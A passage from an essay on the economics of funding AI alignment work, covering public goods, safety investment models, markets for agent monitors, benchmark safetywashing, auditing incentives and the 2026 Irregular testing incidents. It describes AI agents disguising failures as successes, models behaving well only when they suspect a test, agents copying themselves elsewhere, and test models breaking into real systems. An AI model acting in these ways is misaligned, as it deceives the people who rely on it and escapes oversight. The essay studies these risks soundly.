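The startup can refuse to supply its monitor to companies that don't pay, but a research finding is harder to withhold. Suppose a researcher discovers that a common way of punishing models for cheating teaches them to hide the cheating. Every developer could use this finding without using it up, and telling one more developer costs almost nothing. So once the finding exists, the best price for society is zero, but at that price nobody earns back the cost of the research.

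Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, set out this problem for research in general. He also noticed that information is awkward to sell even when the seller wants to charge for it. Before paying for the finding about hidden cheating, a developer will want to know what it is. Once the researcher has explained it, the developer has no need to pay. It could go by the value of the researcher's earlier findings, but then it will overpay for some and miss others. (Judging whether a finished safety tool works is a separate difficulty.)

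Patents help only a little. Arrow's example is a metal found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. In principle, everyone who uses the metal for that reason should pay the discoverer. So should a second inventor whom the discovery prompts to test related metals, and everyone who benefits from what that inventor finds. No patent office could keep track of all this. Information also leaks when a company puts it to use or when employees change jobs. Arrow concluded that private companies will invest too little in research, and that the shortfall will be greatest in basic research, whose results are useful only for further research. Much alignment theory is basic research in this sense.

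Even with a perfect patent, an inventor might not earn the full value of a major discovery. If an invention cuts the cost of making a product from $10 to $9 in a competitive industry, the inventor can charge a $1 royalty and keep the entire gain. If it cuts the cost to $2, an $8 royalty would keep the price at $10, but the inventor may earn more by charging $5 because many more people would buy at $7. Customers would then keep part of the benefit. Arrow tentatively suggested that this biases the market against major inventions.

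Large companies can get around some of these problems by using their research themselves. Arrow thought that they could also bear the risk of failure better, because they run many projects at once. This is one reason to expect big AI developers to employ alignment researchers without subsidies. But a company profits most from a finding that its competitors don't have, and keeping findings secret harms the public more in alignment than in most industries. If a company keeps quiet about a heat-resistant metal, its competitors make worse engines, but if it keeps quiet about a flaw in a common training method, they may release dangerous models, and the resulting harm could reach the company itself.

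Companies do give some research away. Apollo Research and Goodfire both publish findings while selling products, presumably in part because publications attract customers and staff. But how much they publish depends on how much it helps the business, and they have the least incentive to release findings that would help competitors most.

Arrow argued that the government, or some other body "not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", should pay for research, but he did not think this would be easy. Such a body has to decide how much to spend and whom to fund without prices to guide it, and researchers have less reason to be efficient if it covers their costs regardless of results.

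### Results that come too late for investors

Some research would pay for itself eventually, but not soon enough for the people who finance it. The limited partners in a venture fund may want a return of 15% a year. At that rate, $100 million arriving in five years is worth about $50 million today, but only $12 million if it arrives in fifteen. A research programme that costs $20 million and will earn $100 million is therefore a good investment if it takes five years but not if it takes fifteen. A government that discounts the future at 3% a year would value the slower programme's earnings at $64 million.

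In 2015, Budish, Roin and Williams studied whether private companies invest too little in long-term cancer research. A drug trial often has to continue until enough patients have died to show whether the drug prolongs life, so trials take longer for early cancers than for advanced ones. They compared research on different cancers and stages of disease, and found that companies did invest too little in the longer projects. They considered two possible causes: companies may be impatient, or they may worry about losing patent protection, because part of the patent term passes during the trial. Alignment startups rarely depend on drug-style patents, so only impatience is a strong reason to expect the same problem there.

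*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* reports that drug companies mainly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and presents this as contradicting an earlier finding that companies avoid conditions with long survival times. At stage III, about 72% of breast cancer patients and 99% of prostate cancer patients survive for five years, compared with 20% for stomach cancer and 31% for liver cancer at stage IIIA. But breast and prostate cancer are very common in rich countries, and the prospect of high sales could outweigh a longer wait. A comparison that doesn't account for the number of paying patients is therefore weak evidence of how impatient companies are.

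According to the research reviewed in *A double-edged sword*, managers of public companies cut research spending to meet short-term earnings targets, and investors who trade shares rapidly encourage them to do so. A startup's deadline comes from the ten-year life of the fund behind it rather than from quarterly results.

Investors' short horizons may do less harm in alignment than in medicine. If very capable AI systems arrive within a few years, a fifteen-year research programme will come too late for the public as well as for investors. The harm is greatest if such systems are still decades away, or if theoretical work begun now turns out to be the only approach that works on them.

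### When accidents cost the seller money

Companies can still pay for safety when they bear the cost of accidents. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much they would pay in a simple supply chain. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which use it to lower their costs. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine.

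The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safe.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much additional safety training to pay for.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices settle at the level where customers buy all of it.

At each step, everyone chooses whatever brings the most profit, knowing what has happened so far and anticipating how the others will respond.

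The cost to a firm of producing one unit, such as one booking, is

c = a + b/n^β

Here c is the cost per booking, including the average cost of accidents. A booking would cost a with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents when the model has had no additional safety training. The number of safety training examples is n, which is set to 1 for a model with no additional safety training. The exponent β describes how quickly more examples reduce accidents.

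Suppose that a is $50, b is $1 and β is ½. (The numbers in this example are illustrative; Tsoy gives only formulas.) A booking costs $51 with no extra training, $50.10 with 100 examples and $50.01 with 10,000. The first 100 examples save 90 cents per booking, but the next 9,900 save only 9 cents, so at some point an agency should stop adding examples.

To find that point, let A be the profit that an agency loses when its own cost per booking rises by $1, and let λ be the price of one example. Tsoy shows that the agency will train until

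n = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

If A is $1 million and λ is $4, the agency stops at 2,500 examples. It then spends $10,000 on training and loses about $20,000 to accidents. Any other number of examples would bring the total above $30,000.

Competition gives a firm a large gain from cutting its own costs. Suppose ten agencies offer very similar services. If one cuts its cost by $1 per booking, it can take customers from the other nine and gain $1 million. If all ten cut their costs by $1, none gains an advantage, prices fall, and each keeps only $125,000. Under a binding agreement to maximise their joint profit, they would therefore buy only 625 examples each. Without the agreement, each buys 2,500 and ends up $5,000 poorer. This is why Tsoy finds that firms tend to invest more in safety than would be most profitable for the industry.

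Customers may welcome it, since they get lower prices and fewer accidents. When Tsoy counts customers' gains from lower prices as well as profits, the best level here rises to about 1,930 training examples, which is still below 2,500. That calculation leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Including this harm can raise the best level, because training prevents accidents, or lower it, because cheaper bookings lead to more bookings, some of which will end in accidents that training can't prevent.

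The provider has the opposite problem. Its examples are cheap but less relevant to travel agencies, so in Tsoy's model N of them replace only N^ρ of an agency's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Suppose ρ is ½ and each of the provider's examples costs 10 cents. For $1,000 the provider can add 10,000 examples, which replace 100 at each agency. That saves each agency $400, or $4,000 for all ten. If the provider can bargain for half of the savings, it receives $2,000, a profit of $1,000. Going up to 40,000 examples would cost another $3,000 and save the agencies another $4,000. The industry would be better off, but the provider would receive only $2,000 of the additional savings, so it stops at 10,000. The agencies would be willing to pay it to continue, but they each bargain with it separately, and only after it has spent the money.

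In this example the provider's choice makes safety more expensive without making the chatbots less safe, because each agency adds enough examples to bring the total to 2,500. The provider affects the final level of safety only when it trains the model so thoroughly that the agencies add no examples. Tsoy finds this can happen when the provider has many customers, since the same examples help all of them.

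A government could set a minimum level of safety for the agencies. A minimum below 2,500 examples would change nothing, and a higher one would make the chatbots safer but reduce profits. A minimum of 40,000 examples for the provider would raise the industry's total profits by $1,000, although the provider itself would lose $1,000. In Tsoy's model, neither rule reduces the total amount of safety training as long as the companies stay in the market. If the rules are too strict, the agencies may stop using the provider's model or the provider may stop offering it. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with a single firm and no competition, weak regulation could backfire, so this result depends on how the market is modeled.

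Higher fines also increase training, with diminishing effect. Doubling b, the cost of accidents to an untrained agency, increases training in the example by 59%. Subsidies for training would have a similar effect at public expense. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes nothing, because the provider raises its fee to match.

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk, so the finding that competition produces plenty of safety does not apply to it. In the model, accidents are frequent enough to appear in the cost of each booking, they become steadily rarer as training increases, and the firm can pay for them. A disaster caused by a misaligned AI model might happen once, without smaller accidents to learn from, and most of its victims might not be customers. Adding a trillion-dollar harm to b would not help, because a firm that could not pay for the harm would not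 act as if it could. The model is also theoretical, and Tsoy does not check it against what companies spend.

### How much security is worth buying

Tsoy's formula has the same form as one that Gordon and Loeb used in 2002, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, to describe how spending reduces the risk of a computer break-in. They found that, for the kinds of security they modelled, a company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without any security.

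The limit comes from diminishing returns. Under the cost formula above, a company should never spend more than a fraction (β/(1+β))^(1+β) of the expected loss. If β is ½, that is 19%. If β is 1, it is 25%, and as β grows it approaches 1/e, or about 37%. The best amount is often much lower than these ceilings. For example, the travel agency faces a loss of $1 million without training and spends $10,000, or 1%.

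The limit depends on the shape of the formula. If a single purchase removed all the risk, a company should be willing to pay almost the entire expected loss for it.

For alignment, the more important point is that two people can apply the rule correctly and reach very different budgets, depending on whose losses they count. A security manager who follows Gordon and Loeb will count the company's own losses. In the monitor example, these are the deleted files and leaked passwords, plus whatever part of the disaster a court could make the company pay for. If a government applied the same rule to the public's expected loss of $1 billion, the ceiling on spending would be about $370 million.

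### Whether alignment pays for itself

An alignment tax is the money or usefulness a developer gives up to make a system safer. Some people respond to the arguments above by saying that the tax is often negative, meaning that some alignment work makes a system more useful and so recovers its cost. If they are right, developers will do that work even if they care nothing about outsiders.

The best example is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop this method to make models do what people want. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of an ordinary model with over a hundred times as many parameters. The trained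 models did worse on some standard tests, an effect called an alignment tax, but the researchers reduced it by mixing ordinary text into the training.

Tsoy builds a mild version of this idea into the model by assuming that more safety training never makes the product less useful. That assumption may be reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but it would be a poor one for a safeguard that slows an agent down or blocks some of its actions.

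Even where the alignment tax is negative, this is a weaker argument for funding alignment startups than it appears. If a technique makes models more useful, a developer's capabilities team has a strong reason to build it, so a startup may add little extra safety. Such a technique may also fail the capability criterion for an alignment product. A startup could still get the technique into use sooner or make it available to smaller companies.

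The argument also applies only to failures that customers notice. Customers will complain if an agent deletes the wrong folder, refuses a reasonable request or invents a legal case. These failures are common and cost customers money, so a developer that fixes them can charge more. But customers will not notice that a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, or that an agent has quietly copied itself to another company's computers.

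Efforts to please customers can even turn visible failures into hidden ones. Suppose an agent fails at ten tasks out of a hundred and admits it every time. Its developer trains it on customers' ratings, and afterwards it fails at eight tasks but disguises five of the failures as successes. Customers now see three failures instead of ten. They are happier and the developer earns more, although an agent that deceives its users is worse to have in a power station than one that sometimes fails and admits it.

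A product such as Apollo's Watcher covers both kinds of failure, so sales to customers who worry only about the first kind help pay for work on the second, deception. That gives its maker a reason to keep looking for deception, but not to spend much on improving detection. A customer who has never caught an agent deceiving anyone cannot easily tell whether the agents are honest or the detector is bad.

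## Whether buyers can tell which safety products work

Most customers learn whether a product is good by using it. This works badly when the product is meant to prevent something rare. The seller of a monitor for AI agents usually knows more than the buyer about how much work went into it. Good products can disappear from a market like that, even when buyers would pay for them.

### How careless sellers drive out careful ones

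Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, made the argument with used cars, whose owners know their faults and whose buyers don't. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $20,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car ought to sell, but at a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will offer them. The average car on offer is then worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so no buyer should pay $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and the average car left is worth only $5,625 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every lower price, until no cars sell. Economists call this adverse selection. A price that reflects average quality drives away the sellers of the best goods, which lowers the average.

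Now suppose that a company is choosing between two monitors for its AI agents. Both catch ordinary mistakes such as deleted files. One vendor has also spent heavily on detecting agents that deceive their users, while the other only claims to have done so. The careful vendor's monitor costs $400,000 a year to supply and is worth $500,000 to the buyer. The careless vendor's costs $100,000 and is worth $200,000. (These figures are invented.) The market then unravels in four steps:

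1. The buyer can't tell which monitor is which, so it will pay at most the average value, $350,000, for either.
2. The careful vendor would lose $50,000 on each sale at that price, so it leaves the market or stops paying for the research.
3. Buyers realise that anyone still selling at $350,000 is probably careless, and they lower their offers to $200,000.
4. The careless vendor accepts and still makes a profit.

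The buyer and the careful vendor would both gain from a sale at $450,000, but it never happens. Careful vendors could survive if they made up at least two-thirds of the market, because the average monitor would then be worth at least the $400,000 that a careful one costs them to supply.

Buyers learn very slowly from experience whether a monitor works. Suppose a customer's agents make one serious attempt at deception every 200 years on average, and a careful monitor stops 90% of such attempts while a careless one stops 10%. A buyer who starts out thinking the two monitors equally likely, and who learns only whether a disaster has occurred, should be 50.1% confident of having the careful one after a year without a disaster, and 51% confident after ten such years.

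Akerlof described several remedies for such a market, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee is worth little here, because a startup could not afford to pay for a disaster. A brand name helps only if customers eventually notice failures. Buyers can also test products themselves by planting failures, as Apollo Research did when it tested Watcher, and a large company with a security team probably should. But these tests cover only the failures that someone thought to plant.

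Even a careful vendor may not know whether its monitor would catch a deceptive model much more capable than today's, whereas the owner of a used car knows whether it starts in the morning. The vendor's main advantage over buyers is knowing how hard it has tried. An outsider could close that gap by checking the vendor's work, but the check would not show whether the monitor will work on future models.

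### What safety scores measure

Published test scores could help buyers if they measured safety. But a company can safety-wash (present itself or its products as safer than the evidence supports) without saying anything false. For example, a developer might train a larger model, announce that it scores higher on a safety benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule), and not mention that almost any larger model would have scored higher.

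In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how many benchmarks allow this. They used the results of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary tests of ability, such as school mathematics and medical questions, to calculate one capability score per model, based on the combination of tests along which the models differed most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score, with 100% meaning identical order and 0% no relation.

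Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with general capability, while ordinary capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. MT-Bench scores also had a 79.8% correlation with the computing power used to train the models. A developer could therefore have raised its "alignment" score by spending more on training. Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, though they cautioned that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

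The models in that study are now more than two years old, and later results are more mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily agents take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its general quality, where 1 would be a perfect match. So some safety scores do measure something other than ability, but a newer problem is that they don't all measure the same thing.

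*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on each of four safety benchmarks for agents. Three of the benchmarks had results for the same 18 models, and each ranked them differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. AgentHarm scores agents by how much of a harmful task they complete, so an agent that tries and fails looks safer than one that succeeds, which may partly explain the small model's result. On a second benchmark, R-Judge, the same model recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless.

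R-Judge is the closest of the four to a test of a monitor, because it asks a model to read records of what agents did and pick out the unsafe ones. Its main score, called F1, averages two things: the share of unsafe records that the model flags, and the share of its flags that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that calls every record unsafe scores

F1 = 2π/(1 + π)

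In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that flags every record gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the best at recognising harmless records, got 97% of them right but scored only 0.012 higher than the program that flags everything. Buyers would soon notice if a monitor flagged everything, but a vendor could still use this score to hide a high rate of false alarms. Buyers should therefore ask separately for the share of failures caught and the share of harmless actions blocked.

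Benchmarks that measured nearly the same thing did give fairly similar rankings. AgentHarm's rankings had a correlation of 0.72 with those of a separate jailbreak test after Wang and colleagues adjusted for the models' knowledge. They ran each model only once per benchmark, and an apparent trade-off between two benchmarks among seven models vanished when they expanded the comparison to 18, so small comparisons of this kind deserve little trust.

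A larger study found similar results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. BBQ-accuracy, a widely used test of social bias, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. According to Desai and colleagues, it is often the only bias test that developers report when they release a commercial model. A buyer who sees one score labelled "safety" therefore can't assume that another test with the same label would confirm it. Weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, however, since two tests may define bias in different and equally sensible ways.

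### Auditing the developers

An auditor could check the evidence behind the scores. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the fullest proposal for this, recommends that independent experts use non-public information to check the leading AI developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models, including how it uses unreleased models internally and who decides that a model is safe to release. Their conclusions would lapse when the system changed significantly.

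The proposal has four assurance levels, based on how much an auditor must take on trust. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues regard this level as the best of current practice. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, provided an early example when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. The second level gives auditors more internal access and is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet audit at the third or fourth level.

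Brundage and colleagues present audits partly as a remedy for adverse selection. A careless developer can make safety claims similar to a responsible one's while spending less on safety. An audit that exposes the difference lets the responsible developer win contracts from governments and banks, and perhaps get cheaper insurance. The audit also gives the developer and its customers evidence that they took reasonable care, which could matter in court while the legal standard of care for AI remains unsettled.

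In the invented monitor market, suppose an audit costs $30,000 and reliably identifies the careful vendor. That vendor can now charge up to $500,000 and keep as much as $70,000 after paying for the monitor and the audit. The careless vendor won't buy an audit it would fail, so buyers can infer that a vendor without one is careless.

If only careful developers take part in audits, they bear the cost while the public remains exposed to risks from the rest. There are also few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff to evaluate the safety of the most advanced AI. The proposal's many contributors include people from Apollo Research, METR and a company that insures AI, all of which could gain from more auditing, though contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

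### Who pays the auditor

A passing report is worth the most to companies that should fail the audit. In the example, a false pass would let the careless vendor charge up to $300,000 more for its monitor. If the vendor can choose its own auditor, it has a strong incentive to look for a lenient one and pay well above $30,000. An auditor may be lenient without being corrupt, because it knows that clients who receive bad reports tend to go elsewhere.

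Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay should never depend on the audit's result, but that the auditor may still worry about losing future work or access to the next model. Their examples from finance include Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds. They suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay for audits instead, but don't choose among these options because there is little evidence on how well each works.

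Some of the best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain plants must have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Normally a plant chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group continued as before. For the other, they changed the auditor's job in several ways:

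- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop around.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that was high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Other technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. More importantly, the new system led plants to cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

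The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. AI companies would also be harder to audit this way. A second technician can measure the same chimney and get a true figure to compare with the first, but no equivalent instrument exists for deception in a model, so an auditor who misses it might look accurate for years. Random assignment also requires a supply of interchangeable auditors, and very few organisations can test the most advanced models.

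The shortage of clients is just as much of a problem. Other fields often limit auditors to earning 10 or 15% of their fees from any one client. A firm that served only five leading developers and charged them equally would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the usual limits might be impractical for this reason. A firm could meet the limits by selling other services to ordinary companies, but that would take its staff away from work on the most dangerous models.

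Apollo Research proposes embedding evaluators inside AI developers, where they would see more than outside auditors do. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. These evaluators might still lack independence, because someone who works in a company's offices every day, on a contract the company can end, may find it harder than an outsider would to publish an unwelcome finding.

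### Private regulators with a licence

A government could change the auditors' incentives by licensing them. Under a proposal called regulatory markets, the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators to check that companies meet them. Every AI company has to hire one of these regulators. Supporters hope the regulators will compete to find better methods and keep up with the technology more easily than a government department could.

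Regulators might also compete to be lenient, so a lot depends on how the government rewards them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two kinds of reward in a mathematical model. In the model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection methods. AI companies see this decision and then choose whether to develop their systems safely. Skipping safety lets a company move faster, so it does so when it expects not to be caught.

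The first kind of reward, a bounty for each unsafe company that the regulator catches, fails because regulators learn not to invest in good methods. For example, good methods might cost the regulator 1 unit and the bounty might be 1.2. If the regulator invests, the companies notice and behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses 1. If it doesn't invest, the companies behave recklessly and it catches none of them, but it loses nothing.

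The second kind, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, pays every regulator 1.2 in advance and takes the money back if the government discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. A regulator with good methods deters the companies, keeps the payment and ends up 0.2 ahead. A regulator without them loses the payment and ends up with nothing. More generally, the payment g has to satisfy

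g > C/(1 − q²)

where C is the extra cost of good methods and q is the chance that a regulator without them catches an unsafe company. In the example q is zero, so any payment above 1 is enough. The chance appears squared because companies compete in pairs, and the regulator has to catch both if both are unsafe.

Vigilant incentives are less reliable when companies are already reckless and remain so. Even with good methods, the regulator in the example catches each unsafe company 60% of the time, so it catches both only 36% of the time. It expects to be paid 0.43, well below its cost of 1, so it gives up. A bigger payment would solve this, but it would also encourage strict regulation of harmless technology.

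The result also depends on the government discovering what a regulator has missed, which is plausible when an unsafe system causes a visible accident. But if a deceptive AI system causes no trouble until long after the regulator has spent its payment, the threat to take the money back would have little effect. The theoretical model also matches companies with regulators, so a lenient regulator gains no extra customers. In a real market it might, and the government would need to prevent companies from choosing regulators for their leniency.

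### Demand created by law

A company that signs the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agrees to independent outside evaluations if it can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed as of January 2026.

Illinois's SB 315 and two California bills also address the subject. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 resembled a regulatory market. The state's attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Certification would have been voluntary, so the bill relied on this legal protection to attract developers. The attorney general could have revoked a body's licence, a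 rough version of the vigilant incentive. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required auditors to register with the state and allowed anyone to report their misconduct. This would have helped buyers avoid bad auditors without requiring anyone to hire an auditor.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press) and *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (Forbes) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord could bring auditors some very large clients. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that receives an unfavorable audit report risks only embarrassment.

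A law that requires companies to buy audits creates demand for audits, but not necessarily for accurate ones. Gujarat's factories were already required to buy audits when their auditors were passing most of the plants that exceeded the pollution limit. If any auditor's signature satisfies the law, a company has good reason to choose the cheapest auditor.

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the British government's technology department, counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the country, including 84 that specialised in it. The 524 firms employed more than 12,000 people and added about £1 billion a year to the economy. That workforce is surprisingly large compared with the few hundred people worldwide who evaluate the most advanced models. Most of the firms presumably sell something else, such as help with data protection or checks for bias in hiring software.

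The department's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025) found that buyers struggle to judge the quality of assurance services, partly because standards are still immature. The department considered certifying professionals, certifying assurance methods and accrediting firms, and preferred to start with professionals. Certifying professionals is a mild form of the licensing Akerlof described. It would show that an auditor has the right training, but it could not show that the auditor's methods work on a model that behaves deceptively during an audit.

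### The Irregular incidents

Even leading AI developers, which should be the best-informed buyers of safety tests, can miss serious faults in them. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all failed to notice such a fault in cybersecurity tests run with Irregular, a company that evaluates models before their release. The tests were supposed to be simulations, but the models had access to the internet and got into the computer systems of real organisations. This differed from OpenAI's separate break-in at Hugging Face, where the models had escaped from a sealed environment.

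The fault emerged slowly. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents involving Irregular. In a follow-up, Anthropic reported that it had later found a fourth, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. OpenAI and Meta disclosed their incidents in August. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

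The developers mostly pointed to the test set-up. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration in Irregular's testing environment, in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. Neither explanation settles how much the developers should have checked themselves before they switched off their models' safeguards for the tests.

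Irregular largely accepted the blame. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access was available by mistake and that, through "human oversight", a fictional target's name matched a real web address. In a small fraction of runs, models treated the real site as part of the exercise. Irregular says that all the disclosures concern one underlying issue, and that it had fixed the problem before the first of them. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, also cited time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said that the fix was simple and was made on the same day "where everything happened". He presumably meant the day of the discovery, since Google's incidents dated from May.

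In early August, an Irregular spokesperson declined to say whether other clients had experienced the same fault (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular's later account did not give the total number of incidents, and security experts quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* thought it left important questions unanswered. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the policy research institute IAPS said that keeping models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures".

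Even an expert customer would have had trouble spotting the fault from the results. Irregular says that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary monitoring tools are little help because hacking tests are full of suspicious activity even when nothing has gone wrong. Customers could easily see, however, that Irregular typically delivered results within 48 to 72 hours. If a rival had taken longer in order to check its isolation more thoroughly, customers would have noticed the delay but seen no safety benefit in nearly every run.

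Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor, and says it is adding more safeguards and manual review. OpenAI and Anthropic both said in August that they were still working with the company. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) notes that only a handful of organisations can run such advanced tests, including METR and Apollo Research. With so few alternatives, a developer may keep a tester after a public failure, in which case the tester's reputation protects buyers less than it would in a market with more testers.

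## The argument that startups would add to safety, premise by premise

Some supporters of alignment startups agree that markets supply too little safety. Mawby and Landes, whose essay for BlueDot Impact calls for more of these companies, admit at the outset that markets are terrible at pricing it. They want more startups anyway, because they think the alternatives have less money, poorer feedback and fewer ways to reach the people who use AI. AE Studio, a technology consultancy that also does alignment research, has made a similar case, as have Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and the investor Geoff Ralston. Put together, their argument has six premises:

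1. Venture capital is more plentiful than philanthropy and arrives sooner (AE Studio, Hobbhahn, Mawby and Landes).
2. Having to earn revenue steers researchers away from work that nobody needs (AE Studio, Mawby and Landes, and Hobbhahn for some fields).
3. Products bring safety methods into use more widely than papers do (Mawby and Landes, Hobbhahn, Ralston).
4. Methods developed on today's systems will still work on more capable ones (mainly Hobbhahn).
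5. Without these startups, the work would not happen or would come too late (Hobbhahn, Mawby and Landes).
6. The startups do not speed up dangerous development, or not by enough to outweigh the good they do (AE Studio, Hobbhahn).

Money, feedback or distribution alone might be reason enough to found a company. But even with all three, the argument that startups would add to safety fails if their methods stop working on more capable systems, if someone else would have done the work anyway, or if their products make development more dangerous.

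Nearly everyone making this argument could profit from it. Ralston runs a fund, Hobbhahn runs a company, Mawby is founding one, and AE Studio offers to introduce investors to safety startups. That doesn't make them wrong, but Hobbhahn himself openly worries about motivated reasoning, since a founder can almost always find a reason why the profitable choice is also safer in the long run.

### More money, sooner

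Mawby and Landes cite an estimate of about $190 billion for venture capital in AI in 2025. Flapping Airplanes, a young AI company, raised $180 million in one round, about what some of the largest AI safety funders give away in a year. A startup can also look for another investor if it loses one, whereas safety charities depend on a handful of donors. For example, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in six months before FTX collapsed.

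In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn expects alignment researchers to use this much money to run AI systems that take over much of the work of writing tests, attacking models and monitoring agents, which takes a lot of computing power. He thought an organisation could spend $10 million to $100 million on this in 2026 or 2027. Even $10 million is about twice what the AI Safety Fund gave to all 11 of its grantees in December 2025. He also guesses that venture investors move much faster than donors on average.

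But philanthropy may be catching up. In a September 2026 interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), projected that AI fortunes would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Anthropic has since listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* had valued the same promise at about $38 billion.

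Much of this money may go to other causes, such as global health, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. But 5% of Berger's $40 billion would give AI safety $2 billion a year, eight times Apart's old estimate of total spending in the field.

As Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, these donations would depend on the value of AI companies. Venture funding for AI presumably does too, so a crash could shrink both. Donors who own Anthropic shares might also hesitate to pay for scrutiny of Anthropic. Still, grants have already paid for some important independent work. OpenAI brought in two organisations to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and one of them, Redwood Research, is a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

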